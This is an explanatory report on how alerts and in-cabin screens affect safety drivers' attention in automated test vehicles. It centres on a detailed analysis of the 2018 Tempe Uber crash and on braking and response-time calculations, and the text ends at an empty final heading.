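# Alerts and Console Design for Safety Drivers in Automated Vehicles

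## What a safety driver does and why attention fades

A safety driver is the trained person who sits at the wheel of an automated test vehicle, watches the road while the vehicle drives itself, and takes over when it makes a mistake. Companies need safety drivers because an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software meant to perform the whole driving task, must be tested in real traffic before anyone can rely on it. Most places that regulate this testing require at least one human supervisor in each vehicle, according to *Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023), an interview study of 26 safety drivers in China. Uber called its safety drivers vehicle operators, Waymo calls them autonomous specialists, and engineering standards use the term in-vehicle fallback test driver.

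A safety driver may spend much of a shift just watching. People are bad at this kind of work, and the alerts and screens in the cabin can partly make up for this weakness or add to it.

### The job

The industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2019) gives safety drivers a single responsibility: the safe operation of the vehicle whenever the automated driving system (ADS) is driving. It divides this into two duties, anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle during one.

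In practice the work can be broader. After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described what Uber required of its safety drivers in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The drivers had to watch both the road and the ADS, hold their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal, log unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. Uber meant the hovering posture to keep drivers vigilant and to save time in a takeover.

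How much a safety driver can expect the vehicle to help depends on what it is designed to do alone. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5. Most systems on sale are Level 2, or partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) adds that manoeuvres such as overtaking remain the driver's responsibility. A Level 3 system drives under certain conditions and prompts the human to take over when it reaches its limits. A Level 4 system performs the whole driving task within set conditions and, if a problem arises, should bring itself to a safe state, for example by pulling over. A Level 5 system does the same without being limited to set conditions.

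The levels describe what designers intend, which may be well ahead of what the software can do. A Level 4 prototype with a safety driver on board is still Level 4, as Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues point out in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*. The interviews by Chu and colleagues describe Level 3 vehicles that handed over control when they met a situation they could not manage, and Level 4 vehicles that went into their safe state and waited. Neither could cope with everything on public roads, so the driver had to judge from moment to moment whether the vehicle would manage, and step in before the danger arrived without being asked.

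### What carries over from ordinary drivers

Research on alerts relies heavily on studies of ordinary people in simulators or short trials. Chu and colleagues make the same criticism of research on automated vehicles generally. The owner of a partially automated car and the safety driver of a prototype share the central task of watching while a machine drives, and both can be called "supervising drivers". But some differences in their circumstances matter for design.

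Uber's training course for safety drivers lasted at least three weeks and included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies standing in for pedestrians. AVSC recommends fault injection, in which trainers create failures on a closed course for the trainee to catch. A driver trained this way should recognise a failure sooner than a car owner would, but may not be watching when it happens. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research across fields, found poor monitoring among both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. Three weeks of structured exercises is more than simple practice, so training may still help somewhat, but it would be unwise to design the cabin as if training had solved the problem.

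The rules, cameras and threat of dismissal that come with employment did not stop some of Uber's safety drivers from using their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 who had broken its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Supervisors rarely checked the in-cabin video, so there may well have been more.

Long shifts and repeated routes may also affect attention. Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving and required a break only after 4.5 continuous hours, while AVSC suggests a baseline of a 15-minute break every two hours. A half-hour laboratory session is weak evidence of how attentive a driver will be in the fourth hour of a shift. Safety drivers also cover the same routes many times, and the driver in Tempe had completed the same test route 73 times in autonomous mode. Familiarity probably both helps and hurts, since the driver learns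 where pedestrians tend to cross but also learns to expect that nothing will happen.

There is little direct evidence on safety drivers. In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) had seven people act as safety drivers over 25 laps of a route in Sydney. An infrared camera tracked where each person's head pointed, and software compared this with the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, mainly at one busy T-junction. Attention to the surroundings fell as participants grew used to the vehicle. The method classed 10 laps as low attention and 15 as regular, but that split does not measure how common inattention is, because the algorithm sorts any set of laps into two groups. The method also tracked head direction rather than eye movement. The study suggests that the familiar decline in attention occurs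 in this setting too.

Findings from ordinary drivers can reasonably be used to predict the direction of an effect on safety drivers, but with much more caution about its size. A sound that draws a car owner's eyes back to the road will probably draw a safety driver's too. Researchers need to test safety drivers to learn how many seconds the whole response takes and whether anyone still heeds the sound after three months of daily shifts.

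### Vigilance loss and automation complacency

Two processes reduce a safety driver's attention, the vigilance decrement and automation complacency, and they are easy to confuse because both cause the driver to miss things. Vigilance is the ability to stay attentive and detect relevant signals over long periods. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, a 2026 study of rail drivers, defines the vigilance decrement as a falling likelihood of spotting rare but relevant events as time on the task goes on. This can happen without automation, for example to someone watching an empty radar screen. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails, and it depends on what the operator has come to expect of the system.

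*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments on complacency. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer over four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

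After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. This suggests that people stop checking a system once its behaviour settles into a pattern. The experiment compared steady with varying reliability, so it does not by itself show that better automation makes people worse monitors. Developers could vary a test vehicle's behaviour on purpose to keep drivers checking, but AVSC rules out fault injection on public roads.

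A second result is more directly relevant to safety drivers. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference. They became complacent when they had to do other work at the same time. This is a strong reason not to give the driver logging or diagnosis tasks. The evidence that a driver with nothing else to do will stay alert is weaker, since the sessions lasted half an hour and a city street is harder to monitor than a few simulated gauges.

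Driving studies agree with the laboratory findings. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibrating cues for drivers, reports that in a 2009 experiment by Merat and Jamson, people using automation responded to critical events much later than people driving manually, even with an audible request to take over. NTSB investigators cited overreliance on the automation as a finding or a likely factor in two fatal 2024 crashes involving production cars, both covered in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

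In 2012 and 2013, Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, lent an experimental freeway system to employees who had not worked on it. They received two hours of training, were explicitly told to keep monitoring, and knew that cameras were recording them. Favaro and colleagues report that some used personal devices extensively, some fell asleep, and by the end every participant had shown clear inattention. Incautious behaviour occurred in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes, and the effect was evident within two weeks.

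Part of that gap arises because longer sessions allow more time for a lapse. If the chance of a lapse stayed at 11% per quarter of an hour, about 21% of half-hour sessions and 37% of hour-long sessions would contain one. Unless the sessions were very long, the 66% figure implies that behaviour got worse as the drive went on. Waymo has a stake in the result, having cited the trial as a reason for abandoning driver assistance in favour of Level 4, and the employees who took part were not trained safety drivers. Even so, the decline is hard to dismiss, because it happened over two weeks among people who knew they were on camera.

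### Why fewer failures can mean more danger

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why progress in the software can make a test programme harder to keep safe. What matters on the road is the rate of failures that nobody catches, *R*. It is the product of two numbers:

*R* = *f* × *u*

Here *f* is how often the ADS fails dangerously, for example per mile, and *u* is the share of those failures that the safety driver does not correct in time. Engineers work to reduce *f*, but *u* does not stay constant as *f* falls.

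Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prototype makes one dangerous error every 100 miles and its safety driver misses one in 1,000 of them, so an error goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. Engineers then reduce the error rate to one per 1,000 miles. At an average of 25 mph, the driver now waits about 40 hours between errors and misses one in 50. An error now goes uncaught every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before, even though the software makes a tenth as many errors.

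The improvement makes the vehicle safer only if *u* grows by a smaller factor than *f* shrinks. Since *u* can't exceed 1, a system that fails rarely enough will be safe even if the supervisor misses every failure. The most dangerous range lies in between, when failures are too rare to hold the supervisor's attention but too common for the system to be safe without it. Where that range lies for a given vehicle is an open question. The NTSB regards it as well established that operators detect failures less well when failures are rare, but Favaro and colleagues write that researchers still need to quantify the effect in driving.

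Safety drivers still need close supervision when a prototype is mature. AVSC expects driver monitoring to become more important as the time between incidents grows. Some industry guidance has suggested that drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training, but Favaro and colleagues warn against applying that idea to fatigue and complacency, because a more capable vehicle gives its driver less to do.

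### Drift and deliberate distraction

Inattention can be non-deliberate, when a driver means to keep watching but fails, or deliberate, as when a driver picks up a phone. Favaro and colleagues make this distinction and say that their countermeasures mostly address the non-deliberate kind. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because a drowsy or bored driver may reach for a phone to stay awake. The NTSB used both descriptions for the driver in Tempe, treating a 26.5-second look towards her phone earlier in the trip as deliberate and her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency.

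A chime may be enough to refocus a driver whose mind has wandered, because the driver hasn't noticed the lapse. But a driver watching a video already knows they aren't looking at the road, and will treat the chime as a nuisance to silence with the least effort, perhaps a quick glance up. It will change that driver's behaviour only if ignoring it has a consequence, such as a report to a supervisor.

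Many trains require the driver to hold down a pedal or acknowledge a signal at intervals to show that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* cites early experiments in which drivers learned to respond automatically and kept responding correctly even after their awareness of the situation had degraded. If a safety driver can answer a reminder from habit, the response likewise doesn't prove that the driver is paying attention.

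### From alert to safe outcome

For an alert to prevent a crash, the driver has to complete five steps within a few seconds, and a delay at any step uses up some of that time.

1. **Notice.** The alert has to reach a driver who may be reading a tablet or thinking about dinner.
2. **Look up.** Eyes and head return to the road, if they were elsewhere.
3. **Understand.** The driver finds the hazard and realises that the vehicle is not dealing with it.
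4. **Decide.** The driver chooses to brake, to steer or to let the ADS carry on.
5. **Act.** Hands and feet move, and the vehicle then needs time and distance to respond.

A camera can confirm the second step, but this is not enough to show that a driver is engaged. Recent research summarised by Favaro and colleagues finds that understanding the need for action is a key part of engagement, and neither eyes on the threat nor hands on the wheel can establish that understanding. A driver can look straight at a stopped truck and assume that the car will brake. The fourth step is harder for a safety driver than for someone driving by hand, because the ADS is often about to brake, and a driver who intervenes at every doubt leaves the engineers little to learn from.

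Three kinds of alert play a part in this sequence, each with its own trigger. An **attention reminder** responds to the driver's state, such as eyes off the road for too long, whether or not there is a hazard. Its main advantage is that it can get the driver through the first two steps before a hazard exists, but it carries no information about the road. A **hazard warning** responds to something outside the vehicle. The common production example is forward collision warning, which alerts a driver to an imminent frontal crash. A hazard warning can also help the driver understand the situation, especially if it indicates where to look. But it works only when a sensor has recognised the danger, and a warning that uses the same perception software as the ADS may fail to trigger in exactly the cases where the ADS is wrong.

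A **request to take over** is a signal from the automation that it is reaching its limits and the driver needs to take control. Much of the research on driver response concerns these requests. The introduction to *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, links a prompt response to attention sustained throughout the drive, which varies greatly between people. Response times from such studies need care when applied to test vehicles, because participants were often allowed to look away, which a safety driver never is, and were clearly told to take control. The safety driver of a Level 4 prototype may get no such instruction and has to judge when to take control from a reminder, a warning or the view through the windscreen.

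## Working out how much time the driver has to respond

Whether a driver can respond to an alert in time depends on how far away the hazard is, how fast the car is going and how hard it can brake. The Tempe crash illustrates the calculation well because investigators had the vehicle's log of what its sensors detected and a video showing where the driver was looking.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's ADS was heading north on Mill Avenue at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. It struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, well away from any crosswalk.

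### The last six seconds

The NTSB pieced together the following sequence from the vehicle's data and the cabin video.

| Time before impact | Vehicle | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian about 107 m ahead; the ADS classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and "other"; the ADS predicts no conflict | Looking down |
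| 1.5 s | The ADS finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | The ADS recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the ADS plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 s | The ADS disengages | Steers left |
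| 0.7 s after impact | Travels at 37 mph | Brakes |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so a person walking steadily across the road became a new object with no history. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the ADS predicted that she would continue along the next lane with the traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The ADS did not treat the situation as an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the bicycle was fully in the car's path and there was no room left to steer around it.

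The driver had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it was streaming a television show. The car was moving for 31.5 of its 39 minutes on public roads, and she spent 34% of that moving time looking down towards the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue about 23 minutes before the crash. In the last three minutes or so she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. She was looking up every few seconds, but her final glance down lasted five seconds and covered almost the whole period when the pedestrian was visible.

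Once the driver looked up, she was not especially slow to respond. She began steering about one second later and braked about 0.7 seconds after that. The alert probably didn't prompt her steering, since it came only 0.18 seconds before she turned the wheel. Reacting faster would have made little difference, because she needed to be looking at the road two or three seconds sooner.

### Why the ADS held back from braking

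Uber had limited how hard the ADS could brake. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or jerk above 5 m/s³ to prevent a collision. When the ADS detected an emergency, it withheld its planned braking for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression.

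If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits, the ADS would brake as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

Uber used the brief suppression because it feared false alarms. A prototype that often detects nonexistent hazards will brake violently in ordinary traffic, and the car behind may hit it. Uber's fleet had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not link those collisions to false braking, but they show that the worry was plausible. Its investigators accepted that a brief suppression could be reasonable on technical grounds. They objected more to combining it with a design that did not brake when braking could only soften the impact.

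The system relied on the driver to intervene during the suppressed second, but gave her no sign that it had begun. In an early account quoted by the broadcaster KQED, the NTSB stated that "The system is not designed to alert the operator." The final report corrected this. The system did alert her once the suppression ended, but by then the car was less than 4 m from the pedestrian.

If the system had not suppressed braking for one second, the car might have stopped just before hitting the pedestrian. *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a commentary that used preliminary figures of 38 mph and 1.3 seconds, estimated that hard braking at the moment of recognition would have stopped the car inches from her or let it just touch her. The final figures were 43 mph and 1.2 seconds, which put her 22 or 23 m away. Braking at the limit of the tyres would have taken about 21 m,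 so the car could have stopped just short of her only if the brakes had reached full force immediately.

Under Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², which is longer than the car had left. If the ADS had started braking 1.2 seconds before the actual impact, within its own limits and with the pedestrian 23 m ahead, the car would have reached her at about 34 mph instead of 39 mph. With the 20 m/s³ jerk limit that Uber adopted later, it would have reached her at about 22 mph. Removing the suppression would therefore have achieved fairly little unless Uber had also let the brakes come on faster.

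### The backup that Uber switched off

The Volvo had factory-installed forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, part of a package called City Safety that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked whenever a person drove the car, but engaging Uber's ADS turned them off.

According to the NTSB, Uber and Volvo had two technical reasons for this. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between commands if City Safety and the ADS both tried to brake. The companies solved both problems after the crash, which suggests that they could have done so before it.

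Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done. Its engineers created 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement by changing her walking speed and crossing angle. The simulated system detected her as a collision risk at 50 m. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking by itself at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear of its path in 17 of the 20 variations and struck her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

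The result of 17 out of 20 does not mean an 85% chance that she would have lived, because Volvo was testing its own product, assumed the sensors worked ideally, and had the pedestrian walk in a straight line at constant speed. City Safety was also meant to handle pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the test car was travelling at 43 to 44 mph when braking would have started.

Physical tests support the same conclusion, though. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of car at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In European safety tests, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided an adult pedestrian at speeds up to 37 mph. The exact odds are uncertain, but the backup would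 very likely have made the crash less severe.

City Safety's separate sensors and software were an advantage because the ADS's errors in classifying the pedestrian could not affect them. The ADS's alert came 2.3 seconds later than Volvo's simulated warning.

### Calculating the window

The useful number for a designer is the response window *W*, the time between the warning and the last moment at which the driver can start braking and still stop short of the hazard. *W* depends on the car's speed *v*, its deceleration *a* and the time to collision *T*, which is how long the car would take to reach the hazard at its current speed.

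When the warning sounds, the hazard is a distance *vT* away. Stopping takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). The car can use up the difference before the driver has to brake, and it covers that difference at speed *v*, so:

*W* = *T* − *v*/(2*a*)

The Tempe police found that the test car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9.0 m/s². At 44 mph, which is 19.7 m/s, the calculation for Volvo's simulated warning goes like this:

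1. At 2.5 seconds to collision, the pedestrian is about 49 m away.
2. The car needs about 21 m to stop.
3. That leaves 28 m to travel before braking starts.
4. At 19.7 m/s, the car covers 28 m in about 1.4 seconds.

The driver would have had roughly 1.4 seconds from the start of the warning to the first touch of the brake pedal.

The NTSB calculated the response time differently, by subtracting the time needed to stop from the time available. It put the stopping time at 2.1 seconds (the unrounded figure is closer to 2.2). This method would leave the driver 0.4 seconds to respond to Volvo's warning.

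The two answers differ because a braking car covers less ground than a cruising one in the same time. A car braking from 44 mph to a standstill averages 22 mph, so it covers the same distance in two seconds of braking as in one second of cruising. Subtracting the whole stopping time treats the car as if it kept going at full speed while it braked.

The NTSB used this method to work out how long an attentive driver would have had to respond, not to assess Volvo's warning. The car came out of a curve onto the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian was 74 m ahead. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. A driver who spotted her when the radar did would have had 3.5 seconds. Comparing distances instead gives 2.7 and 4.3 seconds. A driver who braked at the NTSB's 1.9-second limit would have stopped about 15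 m short of the pedestrian.

The NTSB's figures are therefore cautious, which is reasonable in a safety calculation. But it is better to calculate the physical limit first and then add an explicit margin, because otherwise readers can't tell how large the margin is.

Some margin is needed because the 1.4-second figure is optimistic. It assumes a dry road, brakes that reach full force instantly and a driver who presses the pedal as hard as the tyres allow. Braking at 0.7 g leaves the driver 1.1 seconds to respond, and braking at 0.5 g leaves half a second. Any delay in the brakes shortens the time by the same amount. On the other hand, the formula assumes that the hazard stays where it is. A pedestrian who keeps walking may be clear of the lane before the car arrives, as in Volvo's simulation, so a driver who brakes a little too late to stop may still miss her.

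The same formula shows that an alert at the start of Uber's action suppression would have come too late. With 1.2 seconds to collision at 43 mph, the driver would have had about 0.1 seconds to respond, which is too little time for anyone.

### Can a driver respond that quickly?

The best comparison for an attentive driver comes from Toxopeus, Attalla and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Response Time to Midblock Crossing Pedestrians*. They put 50 young drivers in a simulator at about 37 mph and had a pedestrian run across the road from the far kerb, 4.35 seconds ahead of the car. The drivers took an average of 1.46 seconds to brake or swerve after the pedestrian first stepped into the road. The middle 70% took between 0.82 and 2.01 seconds.

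The published results for individual drivers can be compared with the time available in Tempe. Of the 50 drivers, 46 responded within the 2.7 seconds that the distance method allows from the end of the curve, and 39 responded within the NTSB's stricter 1.9 seconds. These results fit both the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver would "likely" have had enough time and the view of Visual Expert, a human factors website, that some normal drivers would have hit the pedestrian.

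The simulated crossing took place in daylight, and Toxopeus and colleagues urge extreme caution in applying their results to crashes at night. Police who re-enacted the Tempe approach at night reported seeing a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet (194 m), but Visual Expert's *Death By Uber Part 2* argues that they put the stand-in in the wrong spot. The NTSB's estimate doesn't depend on that figure, because it starts no earlier than the radar detection at 350 feet (107 m). The NTSB acknowledged that even an attentive driver might have missed the pedestrian at that point, since people seldom look beyond the edges of the travel lane while following a curve.

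Volvo's warning would have given the driver much less time to respond than watching the road from the end of the curve. In the simulator study, 23 of the 50 drivers took longer than 1.4 seconds to respond, but they had over four seconds available, and people may react faster when a collision is closer. Toxopeus and colleagues cite a thesis by D'Addario in which the pedestrian appeared only 2.5 seconds ahead, and drivers braked after 1.0 second on average. For a driver already watching the road, 1.4 seconds is probably enough more often than not.

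A driver who is looking at a phone has to look up first. Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues (2011) measured this for the US road safety regulator in *A Test Track Protocol for Assessing Forward Collision Warning Driver-Vehicle Interface Effectiveness*. They had 64 people follow another car at about 35 mph while reading and memorising numbers from a display. The car in front then swerved away to reveal a stationary inflatable car. Most of the drivers received one of several warnings about 2.1 seconds before they would have hit it.

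Drivers who heard a beep took an average of 1.11 seconds to look up. Drivers who had no warning, or only a visual one they could not see while reading, took an average of 1.44 seconds. They looked up at about the time they finished the reading task. With so few participants, the difference between the groups was too small to be statistically reliable. A driver absorbed in a television show has no such task to finish, so 1.44 seconds is not a good estimate of how long an unwarned driver will take to look up.

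Drivers who avoided the inflatable car looked up an average of 0.47 seconds after the warning, compared with 1.24 seconds for those who hit it. At 35 mph and 2.1 seconds to collision, the formula gives the driver about 1.2 seconds to respond if the car could brake at 0.92 g. The drivers who crashed had typically taken all of that time just to look up. A tug from the seat belt produced some of the fastest responses, but 53% of the drivers who felt it still crashed.

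After looking up, the driver still has to brake. *Emergency Braking Evoked Brain Activities during Distracted Driving* reports an average emergency braking time of 0.94 seconds in normal driving and 1.05 seconds with a visual distraction. Both are well within Volvo's 1.4 seconds, but a distraction that adds only a tenth of a second is much milder than one that keeps the driver's eyes down for more than a second after a beep. For a driver like the one in Tempe, it seems safer to add the time to look up to the time an alert driver needs to brake: 1.11 + 0.94 = 2.05 seconds.

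This sum is rough because it combines averages from two different experiments, and a driver's foot may start moving before their eyes reach the road. It also implies a faster response than the one relevant observation of a safety driver. The driver in Tempe braked about 1.7 seconds after looking up, although she steered before the impact and braked after it.

On the 2.05-second estimate, Volvo's warning would have come about 0.6 seconds too late for a distracted driver to stop. The driver would have started braking 9 m from the pedestrian and hit her at about 34 mph, down from 44 mph but still fast enough to kill.

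The calculation can also be reversed to find how far ahead a system must detect a hazard for a distracted driver to stop in time.

| Speed | Detection distance needed at 0.92 g | Detection distance needed at 0.7 g |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 30 m | 32 m |
| 35 mph | 46 m | 50 m |
| 44 mph | 62 m | 68 m |

Volvo's simulated system recognised the pedestrian as a collision risk at 50 m. By this estimate, an average driver could just stop in that distance at 35 mph, but clearly not at 44 mph. Because the estimate is for an average driver, test programmes should plan for longer distances or lower speeds if most of their drivers are to stop in time.

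Warning much earlier has a drawback too, because some alerts would be unnecessary. At 44 mph the distracted driver needs about 3.1 seconds' notice. In *Drivers' comfort boundaries in pedestrian crossings* (2015), 90% of drivers had started to brake by the time a pedestrian walking at 1 m/s was 2.6 seconds away. A warning at 3.1 seconds would come half a second before that point, so it would sometimes sound when an attentive driver, or a properly working ADS, was about to brake anyway.

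It is unclear how much this would annoy people. *What is the effect of the timing of a Pedestrian Forward Collision Warning* (Biesbrouck, Mollu and colleagues, 2016) tested pedestrian warnings at 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 seconds on 48 people in a simulator. Participants rated the two earlier warnings significantly differently from the latest one, presumably more favourably. But a few warnings in a simulator are a poor guide to how a safety driver will feel after hearing them all day.

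### Letting the car brake as well

If a warning can't come early enough for a distracted driver to respond, the car has to be able to brake on its own. In Volvo's simulation, automatic braking began 1.1 seconds after the warning. Drivers on the test track took almost exactly that long to look up after a beep, so the average distracted driver would have looked up just as the car began to slow.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it no longer turned off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while the ADS drove. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies agreed on rules for which system takes priority when both try to brake.

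Uber also removed action suppression in stages, first shortening the delay to less than a second and checking the effect. The ADS could now brake hard even when braking would only reduce the force of an impact. Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, which cuts the time to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to 0.35. The software now kept an object's history when the object's classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Among other changes, Uber brought back a second operator and added a chime for drivers who looked away.

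Uber told the NTSB that neither false alarms, which it had feared, nor unnecessary hard braking had increased under the new settings. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about how the settings would behave at 45 mph. The lower speed was itself a substantial safety measure. A driver warned of a pedestrian 50 m ahead has about 3.9 seconds to start braking at 25 mph, compared with 1.4 seconds at 44 mph.

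Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version recognised the pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. Replaying a crash that the developers have already studied is an easy test, because they know which mistakes to fix. Volvo's separate system is meant to guard against mistakes they have not yet found.

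## Keeping diagnostic work away from the driver

A driver looking at a screen loses most of the response time calculated in the previous section. In the Tempe crash, the screen was a personal phone. Test companies also deliberately put screens in front of safety drivers, because engineers need to know what happened on a drive and the driver is the easiest person to ask.

### What engineers ask for

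Engineers usually want event tags, reasons for takeovers and information about the state of the system. An event tag marks a moment in the drive log for later review. According to the NTSB, Uber's drivers could tag something outside the car (such as a stopped school bus), an unusual action by the ADS, or a problem with equipment in the cabin.

Engineers ask why a driver took over because the log records only that it happened. The driver may have prevented a crash or may just have wanted a break. California's definition of a disengagement, which AVSC quotes, covers only takeovers that follow a technology failure or that safe operation requires. People in the industry often use the term for any switch to manual driving, so a raw count of takeovers can mislead.

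The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2013), divides distraction into visual, manual and cognitive types, depending on whether a task takes the driver's eyes, a hand or their thoughts away from driving. Each of the engineers' requests involves at least two of these.

| Request | Eyes | Hands | Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag an event | Find the right button | Touch the screen | Decide whether the event matters and what type it is |
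| Explain a takeover | Read the options | Touch the screen | Judge how dangerous the situation was |
| Watch the system state | Check the screen repeatedly | Usually nothing | Work out what a message means and whether to carry on |

An event is usually worth tagging because the ADS or another road user has just done something unexpected, and the next few seconds may be the worst time for the driver to look away. This is a problem even though tagging may take very little time in total. In a hypothetical hour with 10 tags, a driver who looks down for two seconds per tag has their eyes off the road for 20 seconds, or about 0.6% of the hour. Watching the system state is a different problem, because the driver has to keep checking even when nothing has happened.

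### Uber's move from two people to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test vehicle. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road. The other, called an event tagger, sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the vehicle's path and noted unexpected behaviour.

In September and October 2017, Uber made the driver responsible for both monitoring and event tagging. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it run more test vehicles, and that a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do along with monitoring. The driver in the Tempe crash had started her training as an event tagger and switched to the combined role on 25 October.

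Claims Journal (2018) reported that most companies, including Zoox and Argo AI, still used two people when the crash happened. It quoted Richard Wallace of the Center for Automotive Research as saying that one person was "clearly cheaper" but that two or even three were common for more demanding tests.

Uber mounted the tablet on the centre stack, over Volvo's own screen. While the car was moving, the tablet showed the route and the car's progress, and accepted only tags that took one or two touches. Uber told drivers to tag an event as soon as possible if conditions were safe. When a driver chose to take over, the tablet showed two icons for 10 seconds, "Critical" for potentially hazardous situations and "Autonomy" for harmless ones, usually odd behaviour by the ADS. Drivers were supposed to press one if they could, then pull over or finish the route before reporting the takeover to a supervisor.

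Uber had clearly tried to keep the tablet simple, and leaving the full report until later was sensible. The 10-second prompt was a worse idea because it appeared just after a takeover, when the driver was steering and braking manually and might still be close to whatever had gone wrong. The time limit also gave the driver a reason to hurry. Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking came back on in manual driving, which offered some protection, but the question could have waited until the car was parked.

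According to the tablet's records, about 19 minutes before the crash the driver received an alert that the ADS was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, tagged the event, and re-engaged the ADS 10 seconds after taking over. Unless the car was standing still, she used a screen while driving by hand.

### What the tablet had to do with the crash

According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, published in May 2018, Uber relied on an attentive driver to intervene when the system failed, but also made that driver responsible for monitoring diagnostic messages on the centre screen and tagging events. The driver told investigators that she had been monitoring that screen. Lina Karam, a professor of computer engineering at Arizona State University, told the Arizona broadcaster KJZZ (2018) that Uber's policy seemed to contradict itself, because monitoring data requires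 an operator to be inattentive.

The final report found that the driver had been looking down towards her phone, not the tablet. She had not touched the tablet since she re-engaged the ADS 19 minutes earlier, and nothing on it had needed a response. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone.

The NTSB accepted that the tablet had simplified the work, but concluded that removing the second person had increased the demands on the driver and taken away a safeguard. The driver now occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The NTSB did not list this extra work among the factors that contributed to the crash, though it did list Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency.

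The Tempe crash is therefore not evidence that tagging causes crashes. It better illustrates the value of a second person, whom the NTSB described as both a way to catch hazards and a reminder to the driver of their responsibilities. A colleague might have spotted the pedestrian in time and, more importantly, few drivers would watch a television show with a colleague beside them.

The crash also illustrates that some of the most dangerous errors do not appear on a diagnostic screen, even when they are obvious to a driver watching the road. The ADS failed to recognise the pedestrian as a pedestrian for more than four seconds, yet it produced no faults or diagnostic messages because none of its components had broken down. A driver watching the console for messages would have missed her too.

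A tablet can also make it harder to supervise drivers, because it gives them an acceptable reason to look down. NTSB investigators noticed a slot just below Uber's tablet that could hold a phone in the driver's view. The cabin camera did not cover that spot, so they could not tell whether the driver had used it. If drivers have no work to do on the centre stack, a supervisor who sees one staring at it knows that something is wrong.

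### How long a glance is too long

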